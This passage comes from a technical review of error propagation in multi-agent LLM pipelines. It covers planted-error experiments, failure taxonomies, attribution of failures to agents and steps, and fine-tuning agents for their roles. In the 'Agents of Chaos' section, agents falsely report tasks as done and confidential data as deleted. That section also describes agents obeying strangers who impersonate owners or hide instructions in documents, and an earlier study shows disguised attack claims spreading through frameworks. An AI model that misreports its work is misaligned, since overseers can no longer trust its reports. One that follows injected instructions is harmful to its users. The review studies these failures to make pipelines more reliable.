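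The model fails because it treats the checks as independent. The published percentages imply that the first check flagged 261 of the 346 errors and missed 85. The two later checks together caught only five of those 85, or 6%. Under the model, the second check alone would have caught about half. The second check flagged about 179 errors, but the first had already flagged at least 174 of them. All three checks were the same program, so if it missed an error once, for example because of an unusual unit, it was likely to miss it again.

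The third check's low detection rate of 10.7% is also misleading because it is a share of all 346 altered figures, and only 24.6% of those were still in the writer's text. If each check flagged only figures that were present, the first caught about 78% of those present, the second 74% and the third 43%. Prose seems to make false figures harder to match, but much less than the 89.3% escape rate suggests.

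Singh and Pawar's advice to put the first check right after the researcher still holds. The data support it even more strongly than their model does, since the later checks found almost nothing new. However, all the altered figures entered at the first stage, so the experiment gives no information about errors introduced by the analyst or the writer, which a check at the first handoff cannot catch.

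### An outdated notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues planted a different kind of error in six open-source software frameworks for connecting agents. The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. LangChain and MetaGPT ran as chains, CrewAI and LangGraph as stars with a manager in the middle, and AutoGen and CAMEL as group chats. Each system had three or four agents with roles such as architect, engineer and reviewer.

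By the end of the runs, every agent in five of the frameworks had adopted the notice. In LangChain, average adoption was 89.2%. Reviewers and quality-assurance agents did not stop the spread.

These rates depend heavily on where Xie and colleagues put the notice. They added it to the first agent's instructions, which developers train models to follow, so that agent was almost certain to act on it. The later agents' rates are more informative, because those agents saw the notice only through other agents' work. Even so, an agent can't tell that a notice is out of date without newer information.

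In another experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted plain false claims as ordinary messages, which is closer to a mistake by another agent. The tasks were data analysis, mathematics and science questions, with 60 runs for each combination of task and framework. In most combinations, the claim reached the final output in at most 5% of runs. The highest rate was 46.7%, for MetaGPT on mathematics, and the next highest was 11.7%. It is unclear why MetaGPT's rate was so high, since LangChain's agents also work in a chain and read all the earlier outputs, but its rate on the same problems was zero.

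This experiment measured the share of final outputs that contained the claim, while the first measured the share of agents that adopted the notice, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable. But the different measures alone cannot explain such a large gap. When Xie and colleagues disguised the claims to attack the system deliberately, the claims reached the final output in at least 76.7% of runs in every framework except CrewAI. An error that appears authoritative therefore seems much more dangerous than a plain mistake. An outdated line in an agent's instructions could do more damage than an occasional false statement in its output.

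The position of the error also mattered. In the two star systems, a notice planted with the manager reached every agent. When it was planted with a worker, it reached only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph, probably because the manager writes to everyone while a worker writes only to the manager, which may ignore the notice. LangGraph's manager also decides which worker acts next, so the worker with the notice may sometimes never have acted. If these rates are shares of the four agents, a run in which only that worker adopted the notice would count as 25%, so the lower averages suggest that in many runs not even that worker adopted it.

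Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. When they intervened at step 2, a run had accumulated 1.0 polluted rounds on average, compared with 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. But this measure counts the false material produced before the intervention, so it would rise with delay even if every correction worked perfectly. It shows that late corrections leave more work to redo, but not that agents resist them.

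Their proposed remedy is a screening layer that splits messages into single claims and sends false ones back for rewriting. It kept the planted claim out of the final output in 89% to 94% of runs and used about 21,000 to 58,000 tokens per usable result.

### Three models revise the same answer

In the experiments they report, Jamshidi and colleagues asked a model a question on one of ten topics, such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. The next model received the original question and the first answer and wrote a new version. In half of the runs, a third model did the same with both earlier answers. The researchers planted no errors in any of the answers. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, which produced 1,250 answers.

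In the three-agent chains, the hallucination score (lower is better) fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy, a separate measure, also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. In the two-agent chains, the hallucination score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 and accuracy from 0.795 to 0.790.

It isn't clear that the extra agents caused the improvement. GPT-5.3 wrote 500 answers with an average score of 0.417564, and LLaMA-3-70B wrote 250 with an average of 0.272413. These counts and averages exactly match those for all first answers and all third answers, respectively, so GPT-5.3 must always have gone first and LLaMA-3-70B third, with DeepSeek-V3 in between. The score could have fallen because a third agent corrects errors, or because LLaMA-3-70B's answers score low in any position. Jamshidi and colleagues use the same numbers both to credit longer chains with fewer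 hallucinations and to rank LLaMA-3-70B as the most reliable model.

A smaller comparison of all six possible orders partly separates the two explanations.

| Model that wrote last | Final hallucination score | Final factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.263 and 0.271 | 0.772 and 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 | 0.776 and 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 | 0.789 and 0.791 |

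GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it answered first and about 0.33 when it answered last, with two earlier answers in its context. The earlier answers seem to lower the score by about 0.09, and replacing GPT-5.3 with LLaMA-3-70B at the end lowers it by about another 0.07. A little more than half of the improvement would then come from revision and the rest from the choice of model. But the paper doesn't report how many runs this comparison used. It also doesn't test a chain that uses one model three times, or report a result for LLaMA-3-70B answering alone, which would be the simplest test of whether the chain is necessary.

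The earlier answers lowered GPT-5.3's hallucination score without making it more accurate. Its accuracy was 0.792 when it went first and about 0.790 when it went last. To see how this can happen, it helps to look at how Jamshidi and colleagues calculate the score. They split each answer into single claims and combine a language model's judgement with a comparison against reference facts. For the comparison, each claim gets

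h = [(1 − s) + λψ] / (1 + λ)

where s is the claim's similarity to the closest reference fact, ψ measures its resemblance to known patterns of hallucination, and λ sets how much that resemblance counts. The formula for ψ gives 0.5, and not zero, to a claim with no resemblance to any pattern. With λ = 1, a claim that matched a reference fact perfectly would still get 0.25. A score of 0.272 therefore doesn't mean that 27% of the claims are false, and the score can fall because the wording moves closer to the reference facts.

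An answer can also get a better hallucination score by making fewer claims. Jamshidi and colleagues matched claims between consecutive answers and sorted the changes. They classified 35.2% as corrections, 19.4% as errors that became milder, 21.3% as errors that stayed the same, and 7.3% as errors that got worse. Another 11.4% were claims that disappeared, and 3.8% were true claims that the next agent distorted or needlessly removed. Deletions and damage to true claims may explain why accuracy fell along with the hallucination score.

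A single model with retrieved documents was more accurate than the three-agent chain. It scored 0.815 in one of the paper's comparisons and 0.798 in another, compared with 0.769 for the chain. However, the single model also had a higher hallucination score.

The paper's experimental plan also includes planted errors and chains of five and seven agents, but the paper reports no results for either. The study therefore doesn't measure how often an agent recovers from a known error, and its claims about the stability of long chains are based on equations, not on runs of that length.

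### What later agents could see

The three studies gave later agents very different chances to notice an error.

| | Singh and Pawar | Xie and colleagues | Jamshidi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Altered figure in the first agent's text | Outdated notice in one agent's instructions | The models' own errors |
| What later agents saw | Only the previous agent's text | All earlier outputs, a shared chat or the manager's messages, depending on the framework | The original question and all earlier answers |
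| Their task | Calculate, write up, edit | Design, build, review | Improve the answer |
| Measure | Altered number still in the report | Share of agents that used the notice | Average score over all claims |
| Result without checks | 60.7% survived | 89% to 100% adoption from the first agent or manager | Score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 |

In the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues ran, every agent could answer the question from its own knowledge and compare the result with the earlier answers. The topics, such as DNA and vaccines, appear often in training data. Singh and Pawar's analyst did not have the filing and was unlikely to remember one company's costs in a particular year. Similarly, the analyst in the contract example received a start date without the clause it was based on.

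*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed what a later agent could see while keeping everything else the same, which none of the three studies did. It used two agents, one that drafts an answer and one that reviews it. The reviewer answered each question with and without the draft, and with and without its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or the layout of a database. In all 25 combinations of five reviewer models and five sets of questions, the draft made a bigger difference to accuracy when the reviewer had no evidence of its own. This supports the idea that access to sources makes agents less dependent on earlier agents' output.

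However, evidence did not fully protect the reviewers from errors in the draft. With their evidence but without the draft, they answered 2,667 questions correctly. After reading the draft, they got 297 of these wrong (11.1%), and in one combination the rate was 32%. The 2,667 include questions the draft got right, so the rate for wrong drafts alone must be higher. Gong and colleagues examined 82 of the changed answers and found that 77 exactly matched the draft's wrong answer.

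The effect was also hard to remove. Calling the draft "unverified tool output" made no measurable difference, and neither did an instruction to prioritize the evidence. Having the reviewer answer before seeing the draft didn't help either. When Gong and colleagues reversed the conclusion of a correct draft, accuracy fell in all 11 combinations they tested, and when they corrected a wrong one, it rose in all 11.

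A more accurate upstream model made fewer errors, so reviewers lost fewer correct answers, but they still copied some of the errors that remained. Fine-tuning the first agent in a pipeline could likewise make it err less often without helping later agents correct the errors that remain.

### How the task and the scoring change the result

Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the same task, improving an answer. A false claim stayed in a form that the next agent could recognise, and looking for such claims was part of that agent's job. In the financial pipeline, each agent had a different job, and the next agent used a false figure as input for its own work. In Xie and colleagues' systems, the notice was a working assumption about where to get data. Pipelines with a separately trained agent for each role resemble these last two cases more than they resemble repeated revision, so the falling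 score in *Hallucination Cascade* is a poor guide to how such pipelines would behave.

The measures also detect different errors. Singh and Pawar follow individual numbers, so they would miss new errors that an analyst introduced. Jamshidi and colleagues average over every claim in an answer, including new ones, so one serious error can have little effect on the score. In an answer with 20 claims, a single claim that went from fully supported to completely false could raise the score by at most 0.05. The similarity part of the score might hardly change, because a sentence that gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion is very similar to one that gives $63.1 billion. The Boeing error could therefore pass through such a chain unchanged while the average score improved at every step.

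Scoring can even count a good correction as an error. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scores an experiment in which a planner, a booking agent and an advisor prepared a trip with three planted errors. The original scoring compared each agent's output with reference facts and treated some reports of a teammate's error as new hallucinations. An agent that wrote "the planner lists five days, but the trip lasts seven" could lose points for mentioning the five days. Xie and colleagues avoid this by not counting an agent that explicitly rejects the planted notice. Singh and Pawar describe no such rule for their number matching, so their survival rates may include figures that an agent mentioned only to correct.

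Most of the models in the three studies are old. LLaMA-3-70B, gpt-4o-mini and the first version of DeepSeek-V3 are from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is from 2025. Two of the studies name the models that ran their agents, and only one of those models, GPT-5.3, is from 2026. Xie and colleagues name gpt-4o-mini for their screening layer but don't say which model ran the agents. Newer models may recover from errors more often, so the exact rates could be out of date. But Gong and colleagues included newer models as reviewers, such as GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-plus, and wrong drafts lowered the accuracy of all five models they tested.

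## What records of failed runs show about where errors start

Researchers who inject an error know where it is, but a developer whose pipeline fails in ordinary use has to work backwards to the mistake from only a wrong answer and a log of what the agents did. To study such failures, researchers collect many logs, have people or language models label what went wrong in each run, and identify the agent and step responsible.

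### Fourteen types of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes more than 200 logs from seven open-source systems. The logs average over 15,000 lines each. In some systems, such as ChatDev and MetaGPT, agents design, write and test software as a company would. In others, such as AppWorld, a supervisor gives work to specialists. Six of the systems, running on GPT-4o and Claude-3, failed 41% to 87% of their tasks, but the tasks differed too much to rank the systems by these rates.

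The annotators described each problem they found, without starting from a list of possible failures. They grouped the descriptions until they found no new types in further logs, and ended with 14 types in three groups.

| Group | Share of labelled failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.8% | Disobeying the task's requirements; disobeying the agent's role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
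| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early; missing or incomplete verification; incorrect verification |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are percentages of the labelled failures, not of the runs. A second diagram in the same paper gives 37%, 31% and 31%, which would make verification a much larger share of the failures.

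Three annotators also labelled 15 logs independently to test whether the definitions were clear. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was only 0.24 in the first round of five logs. The annotators then rewrote, merged and split the types, and reached 0.88. When OpenAI's o1 model applied the finished definitions, its kappa with the experts was 0.77. People can therefore learn to apply the labels consistently, but their agreement doesn't show that a labelled problem made the run fail.

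The main drawback for studying cascades is that none of the 14 types covers false statements. An annotator reading the contract pipeline's log would probably label the reviewer's approval as failed verification, but would have no obvious label for the extractor's wrong date, where the errors began.

### Which failures role training could reach

The names of the groups are a poor guide to what training could fix. Two of the types under "specification" are agents disobeying their instructions, though the name suggests the developer is at fault. Fine-tuning an agent on good examples of its role could plausibly make it disobey instructions, repeat steps and drift off the task less often. It could also improve weak checking, if the examples show a reviewer finding errors, and teach an agent to pass on information that it would otherwise leave out.

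Other failures have causes outside the agent's weights. Training can't restore conversation history that the software has dropped, supply a missing stopping condition, or add a verification step to a pipeline that has none. A developer could train the reviewer in the contract example to ask for clause 2, but the reviewer would also need a way to ask.

The percentages don't show how many failures training could prevent, because the same type of failure can come from the model or from its instructions. An agent that disobeys a requirement may have overlooked it, or it may have received two requirements that conflict. To separate these cases, a researcher would have to change the model and the instructions one at a time and see which failures went away.

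Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better base models alone won't be enough to prevent failures. They compare multi-agent systems to organizations, where a flawed structure can cause catastrophic failure even when the members are skilled. They also tried clearer role descriptions and changes to the systems' structure, and found that simple fixes helped only to a degree. One fix improved ChatDev's results by 15.6%.

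The conjecture is most convincing for failures where information is missing. It is less convincing for disobeyed instructions and repeated steps, because newer models may make these errors less often than GPT-4o and Claude-3. The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning, which also changes the agents but not the structure.

### Naming the agent and the step

A failure type doesn't tell a developer which agent to train. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a test for that. Take a failed run τ, replace one agent's mistake with the correct action, and let the rest of the run follow from the correction. If τ′ is the corrected run, and Z is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, the mistake is decisive when

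Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest counts as the cause. In the contract pipeline, the extractor's wrong start date is a decisive mistake, because the right date would have led to the right deadline.

Three experts applied this test by reading logs and judging what a correction would have changed. They labelled 184 failed runs from 127 systems to form the Who&When dataset. The work took 84 hours in total, about 27 minutes per run, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models, which at best named the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%.

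Three later studies tried to do better.

| Study | Failed runs tested | Right agent, at best | Right step, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, May 2025 | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 443 | not measured | 42.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Xia and colleagues, July 2026, short runs | about 42 | 69.0% | 38.1% |
| Xia and colleagues, July 2026, long runs | about 24 | 62.5% | 37.5% |

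The rows show no clear trend because the studies used different runs and gave the models different information. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used only runs that ended in a plausible answer, and the models had to decide whether the answer was wrong before they looked for the step where the error started. Gemini 2.5 Pro located the step most accurately when the whole log was in one prompt, at 41.1%. GPT-5 reached 42.7% when it received the log one step at a time. These results probably understate what the models can do on ordinary logs, because the study excluded every run on which four models already agreed. Tool-use errors were by far the hardest to locate, and five commercial models found the right step for only 11.6% of them on average.

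Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that Who&When leaves out evidence a developer would normally have. Its logs record what each agent wrote, but not everything the agent had in its context. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of its runs, the source of the failure can't be reliably identified from such a log. Their own dataset, TraceElephant, also records each agent's input and instructions. With the full logs and the correct answer to the task, GPT-4o named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. With only the agents' outputs, the figures were about 54% and 17%. The best results in the paper's table come from a version that also reran part of each failed run to check suspected errors.

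*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentLocate, a method for training a model to identify which agent caused a run to fail. A judge model picks an agent, three evaluators criticise the choice, and their criticism is used to train a LoRA adapter for the judge. On short runs from Who&When, a small Qwen model identified the right agent 38% of the time before this training and 69% after it.

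Role training worked here, but the test was small. The percentages imply about 42 short runs, so the true accuracy behind the 69% could be anywhere from about 54% to 81%. Accuracy fell to 52% with five evaluators instead of three, then rose to 67% with seven, which looks more like chance than an effect of the method. The judge also has an easier job than a reviewer in a pipeline, because it knows that the run failed. On Liu and colleagues' difficult selection, GPT-5 could tell right final answers from wrong ones only 71% of the time.

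### Why the step is harder to find than the agent

Models identify the agent responsible for a failure more accurately than the step where the error occurred, partly because there are far fewer agents than steps to choose from. The long runs in Who&When have five agents but average 50 steps. A model can also name the right agent for the wrong reason, for example by picking the one that wrote most of the log.

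Early mistakes are also hard to detect at the step where they occur. A planner that misunderstands the question can write a sensible plan, and the mistake becomes visible only when a search returns nothing many steps later. In Magentic-One, a system with a central planner, Chen and colleagues' method found the right step in 52% of runs when the decisive mistake came in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it came in the first third. Most of Magentic-One's decisive mistakes came early.

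This may also be why models tend to blame the wrong roles. Xia and colleagues found that several methods most often wrongly blamed verification and web-browsing agents. They suggest that upstream mistakes first become visible there, so the judge mistakes a symptom for the cause. However, these agents were also among the most frequent actual sources of failure, and a judge could blame them too often just by learning which roles usually fail.

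People also find it harder to identify the step where an error started than the agent responsible. Chen and colleagues had three annotators work independently, and their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). In AgentHallu, annotators initially agreed on the step in 78% of cases.

Despite these limits, the labels in TraceElephant give some idea of where failures start. Agents that browse the web, run tools or edit code were responsible for about half of the failures, and planners and orchestrators, which divide and assign the work, for 18% to 29%. An extractor that reads documents resembles the first group, which is some reason to train it before the writer or the reviewer.

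### Training on another agent's mistakes

A developer could use these methods to choose training data. A model would read each failed run, identify the agent that caused the failure, and add the run to that agent's training set with a corrected output. At current accuracy, many of the examples would go to the wrong agent.

Suppose a pipeline of four agents produces 1,000 failed runs, and the reviewer caused 100 of them. The judge identifies the right agent 60% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three. It correctly attributes 60 runs to the reviewer. It also misattributes 360 of the 900 failures that other agents caused, and assigns a third of those, 120, to the reviewer. The reviewer's training set then has 180 runs, and another agent made the mistake in two thirds of them. If the judge finds the right step only 30% of the time, about 30 of the 180 examples correct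 the actual mistake.

The fewer mistakes an agent makes, the worse its training set. If an agent caused 700 of the 1,000 failures, 91% of the runs in its set would really be its fault. If judges also tend to blame verification agents, the reviewer's set would be worse than calculated here.

Training agents on failures wrongly attributed to them could do harm as well as waste effort. A reviewer wrongly blamed for approving a sound memo would learn to object to sound memos, and its objections could turn right answers into wrong ones. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem when it must divide credit for a final answer among several agents.

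Even a perfect judge would need a rule for which agent to blame, and the studies use different rules. Zhang and colleagues blame the agent that made the earliest decisive mistake. Chen and colleagues blame a later checker if its job was to catch the error and it still could have. Suppose the reviewer in the contract example had received the contract and approved the memo anyway. Under the first rule, the run would go into the extractor's training set, where it might lower the origination rate, while under the second it would go into the reviewer's, where it might raise the recovery rate.

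### Removing one agent at a time

Removing an agent is another way to find out which roles matter. In *PublicAgent*, Montazeri, Feng and Sha (2025) built a system that uses public data to answer questions such as which area of Washington has the most electric cars. One agent clarifies the question, another finds a dataset, a third analyzes it and a fourth writes the report. Montazeri and colleagues removed each agent in turn and left an orchestrator to do its work. They ran 50 questions on five models, and a judge model compared the reports with those of the full system.

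Without the agent that finds data or the agent that analyzes it, the system often produced nothing useful. Without the clarifying agent or the report writer, it usually still produced a report, but a worse one. The paper reports 243 to 280 complete failures when either of the first two agents was removed, but each removal covered only 250 runs, so it isn't clear what the count refers to.

The distinction between essential and helpful roles is plausible, but it may reflect the agents' tools more than their skill. The data agent searches outside repositories and the analyst runs code. If removing these agents also removed their tools, the orchestrator could not do their work, however capable its model was. The other two roles mainly rework text, which any language model can attempt.

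Some of the results can also be read another way. With GPT-4o mini, the full system scored only 42% on factual consistency in comparisons with the version without an analyst, counting ties as half a win. This means the judge slightly preferred the reports written without an analyst, but Montazeri and colleagues take it as a sign that the model depends on the analyst for its facts. The judge also rated whether a report was consistent with itself, not whether it was true, so a coherent report on the wrong dataset could score well, just as the contract memo satisfied its reviewer.

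A developer deciding which agent to train can learn from removal tests how much depends on a role, but not how often the agent in that role makes mistakes. If the data agent is essential but already makes almost no mistakes, training it would gain little.

### Agents at work among people

The runs in all these datasets come from benchmarks. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead observed six agents in a live setting for two weeks. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had their own email accounts, a shared chat, persistent memory and control of a virtual computer. Twenty researchers interacted with them, and many tried to make them fail, for example by impersonating an owner or hiding instructions in documents.

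Even without provocation, the agents frequently got stuck while setting themselves up, and people had to install software for them. Scheduled tasks often didn't start, partly because of bugs in OpenClaw, the software that connected the models to their tools. Fine-tuning the agents would not have fixed those bugs.

In some of the 11 case studies, agents obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to one another. The study was designed to provoke failures, and a single example is enough to prove a weakness, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often agents do these things in ordinary work.

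In several cases, agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not. Some said they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. The researchers may have provoked these situations, but the agents produced the false reports themselves. In a pipeline, the next agent would accept the reported deletion as fact and carry on, and only checking the computer itself would reveal the error.

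### Errors that never reach the records

We can't calculate an agent's origination rate from failed runs alone, because we also need to know how often the agent got things right. Zhang and colleagues kept only failures. Chen and colleagues started with 380 runs but labelled only the 220 that failed. AgentHallu includes 250 runs without a hallucination, but the selection favoured runs the judges disagreed on, so the proportions don't reflect ordinary use.

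Records of failed runs also leave out errors that a later agent repaired, so they misrepresent where errors start even when every label is right. The earlier model of four agents, each with an origination rate of 0.10 and a recovery rate of 0.30, shows how large this distortion is.

| Agent | Tasks on which it introduces an error | Share of final failures that it started |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0% | 16% |
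| Second | 9.0% | 20% |
| Third | 8.4% | 27% |
| Fourth | 8.0% | 37% |

All four agents are equally reliable, but the last one starts more than twice as many of the recorded failures as the first, because no later agent can repair its errors. Later agents repair almost two fifths of all errors, but a collection of failed runs includes none of those repairs. A developer who wanted to know the recovery rate, or whether fine-tuning had lowered it, would have to examine successful runs as well or deliberately plant errors.

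The cause of a failure is also difficult to establish from a log. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, it depends on what would have happened after a correction, which a reader can only guess. Rerunning the pipeline with the correction is better, but language models don't produce the same output every time. If a pipeline fails on a task half the time, a rerun will succeed half the time even when the correction makes no difference. A fair test would repeat the run many times with the correction and many times without it.

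Some failures may not be any one agent's fault. When Chen and colleagues reran failed runs, they checked only the three steps after a correction, because flaws in a system's design often meant that fixing one step didn't save the run. Attribution methods still blame an agent in such cases. Xia and colleagues, for example, prompt their judge to choose one agent even if none made an obvious mistake. If the extractor passes on an end date and the analyst reads it as a notice date, the judge will blame one of them, although the fault lies in the label on the form.

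## Training each agent on examples of its own role

To train on failed runs, a developer first has to find out which agent was at fault, and current methods often get this wrong. Most methods that teach agents by example avoid the problem by starting from successful runs. They train a model for each role to imitate what the agent in that role wrote.

### Why developers train specialists

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia, argues that small models should do most of the work in systems of agents. It defines a small model as one that runs at a useful speed on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion weights. An agent's prompt already limits a general model to a small part of what it can do, so the paper argues that a small model trained for that part would be enough.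 Running a model with 7 billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion, and fine-tuning it takes only a few hours on a graphics processor.

Belcak and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can make a small model as reliable as the task requires, and that pipelines split work into subtasks so simple that a broader understanding of language adds little. They are answering the usual objection that a larger model of the same generation will do any language task better, however narrow the task. Their argument is convincing for the origination rate e, because a task such as copying a date from a contract into a form is narrow, and training on examples of it should reduce mistakes.

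The argument is less convincing for the recovery rate r. An analyst agent might flag a start date of 1 November as doubtful because companies often amend contracts a few months after signing them. That fact has nothing to do with date arithmetic, so training only on date arithmetic does not specifically train a model to use it. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends small models for most agents, but recommends large ones for complex reasoning, long documents and safety-critical judgement, all of which a reviewer's job often involves.

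Fine-tuning can also make an agent's output format more stable. Ordinary software often reads this output and accepts only one format, so a model that sometimes switches formats causes failures. Training on a single format lowers e for this kind of error. But software can detect a missing field immediately and have the agent try again, so recovery from such errors is high even without training. A format check would not catch the error in the contract example, where the extractor's form was valid but had the wrong date.

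The argument most relevant to r is that specialists make more varied mistakes, so a reviewer is less likely to miss what the analyst missed. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) warns that a single model that does a task, improves the system and judges the result may reinforce its own errors. In *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), Subramaniam, Du and colleagues trained copies of one model on different data and found that the copies' answers stayed more diverse than those of a single fine-tuned model.

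Agents that give diverse answers can still make the same errors. One of Subramaniam and colleagues' measures compares answers only among agents that agree with the majority, so it shows that agents reach the same result by different routes. Another measures how often agents disagree with the majority, which is closer to what a reviewer needs. Over several rounds of training, this rate held steady for the separately trained agents but fell for the single model. But it doesn't show whether two agents are wrong on the same questions, which determines how many errors a reviewer misses.

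### Turning successful runs into training data

Belcak and colleagues outline a procedure for replacing a large general model with small specialists. The developer records every call to the model except those that talk to the user, removes private data, and groups similar calls into tasks. The developer then picks a small model for each task and fine-tunes it on the recorded calls, often with LoRA. Belcak and colleagues suggest 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb. The developer can also filter the records by whether the whole job succeeded.

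Zhao, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *SiriuS*, built a version of this for pipelines. They reason that a run that ended with the right answer probably contains useful work by every agent, even if nobody can tell which steps mattered. For the contract pipeline, the procedure would go as follows:

1. The developer runs the untrained pipeline on 1,000 old contracts whose notice deadlines are known, and logs each agent's complete input and output.
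2. The developer keeps the runs whose memo gives the right deadline and sets the others aside.
3. The developer splits the kept runs by role. The extractor's training set pairs contracts with forms, the analyst's pairs forms with deadlines, and so on.
4. The developer trains one model or adapter on each set.
5. The trained agents replace the untrained ones, with the same prompts and handoffs. The developer can then run the new pipeline to collect more data and repeat the process.

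The filter in step 2 comes from work on single models such as *STaR* (2022), which trains a model on its own explanations when they lead to the right answer. *STaR* notes that many poor explanations pass this filter when the model can easily guess the right answer, as with yes-or-no questions.

In a pipeline, the filter also removes most of the examples from which an agent could learn to handle a faulty input. In the four-agent model with e = 0.10 and r = 0.30, about 782 of 1,000 runs end with a correct result and go into the training sets.

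| Agent | Faulty inputs in 1,000 runs | Kept runs in which it repaired the error | Kept runs in which it passed the error on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 100 | 25 | 34 |
| Third | 160 | 43 | 34 |
| Fourth | 196 | 59 | 0 |

The last column counts runs in which a later agent repaired the error. These runs ended with a correct result, so the filter keeps every output in them, including the output of the agent that accepted the error. The second agent's training set therefore has more examples of passing errors on than of repairing them. If no agent can repair the error, as with the extractor's start date, every run that contains it fails. The filter removes those runs, so the analyst trains only on correct forms.

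Zhao and colleagues also recover some of the failed runs. An extra agent that has the right answer comments on one agent's output, and that agent tries again. It then rewrites its new output to read as if it had found the solution directly, without mentioning the feedback. The later agents run again from there, and if the final answer is now right, Zhao and colleagues add their outputs to the training sets.

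This adds difficult tasks to the data, which should help lower e. But it removes the error before the later agents receive their input, so they again train on corrected work. If the developer repaired the extractor's form, the analyst would learn to calculate a deadline from the right start date, but not how to handle a wrong one.

### Trained on good inputs, used on bad ones

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a machine to copy an expert's actions, met this problem long before language-model agents existed. When a program learns to drive from recordings of a good driver, the recordings show only a car near the middle of the lane. Once the program's own car drifts towards the edge, the program is in a situation the recordings don't cover, and it may make further mistakes.

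Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a learner errs with probability ε at each step in the situations the expert met, and the task has T steps. In the worst case, a first mistake at step t spoils that step and every later one, T − t + 1 steps in all. Adding this up over all the steps where the first mistake could happen gives at most

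ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

wrong steps on average, so the damage grows with the square of the task's length. With ε at 1%, a task of 20 steps has up to 2.1 wrong steps, and a task of 40 steps has up to 8.2.

The two-rate model behaves the same way when r is zero. In the chain of four with e = 0.10, an average of 0.9 stages per task are wrong, close to the worst case of 1.0, compared with 0.67 when r = 0.30. The squared growth makes little difference over four stages, but its cause applies to a pipeline of any length. Examples with correct inputs contain no information about recovery, and neither does a test on held-out examples from the same source.

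The worst case is probably too pessimistic for language models. A driving program starts with no knowledge of driving, but a language model is pretrained on a great deal of text that contains mistakes and corrections, so after fine-tuning it may keep some of its ability to recognize that an input may be wrong.

There is good evidence, though, that faulty text in the context makes a model's own work worse. In the experiment mentioned earlier from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025), models did the simple task of looking up numbers and keeping a running total over many turns. They were given the plan and all the facts they needed. The more of a model's earlier answers the researchers replaced with wrong ones, the less accurate its later turns were. The effect also appeared in larger models, but it was much weaker in models that reason at length before answering.

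That experiment concerns a model's own past answers, while an agent in a pipeline receives another agent's answers. If the effect carries over, an agent that receives a faulty answer may add new errors to it.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner acts by itself, and the researchers record the situations it gets into. The expert then marks what it would have done in each one. These examples join the training data, the learner trains again, and the cycle repeats. The average number of extra mistakes is then at most about

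u × T × ε

where u is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and ε is now the error rate in situations that the learner itself gets into. If a mistake costs at most two steps, the 20-step task has about 0.4 wrong steps instead of 2.1. The gain depends on mistakes being repairable. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u is as large as T and the square returns.

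For the contract pipeline, a developer would run the trained extractor, collect the forms it produces, including any mistakes, and have an expert write what the analyst should do with each one. The developer has to repeat this each time the extractor is retrained, because it will make different mistakes.

The expert also has to consider what the analyst can see. An expert who has the contract would write "31 May 2027" as the answer for the form with the wrong start date. An analyst trained on that example would learn to hallucinate dates that its input doesn't support. In a better example, the analyst would ask for confirmation that the start date comes from the main contract. This works only if the pipeline can answer the question.

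### Four experiments on role training

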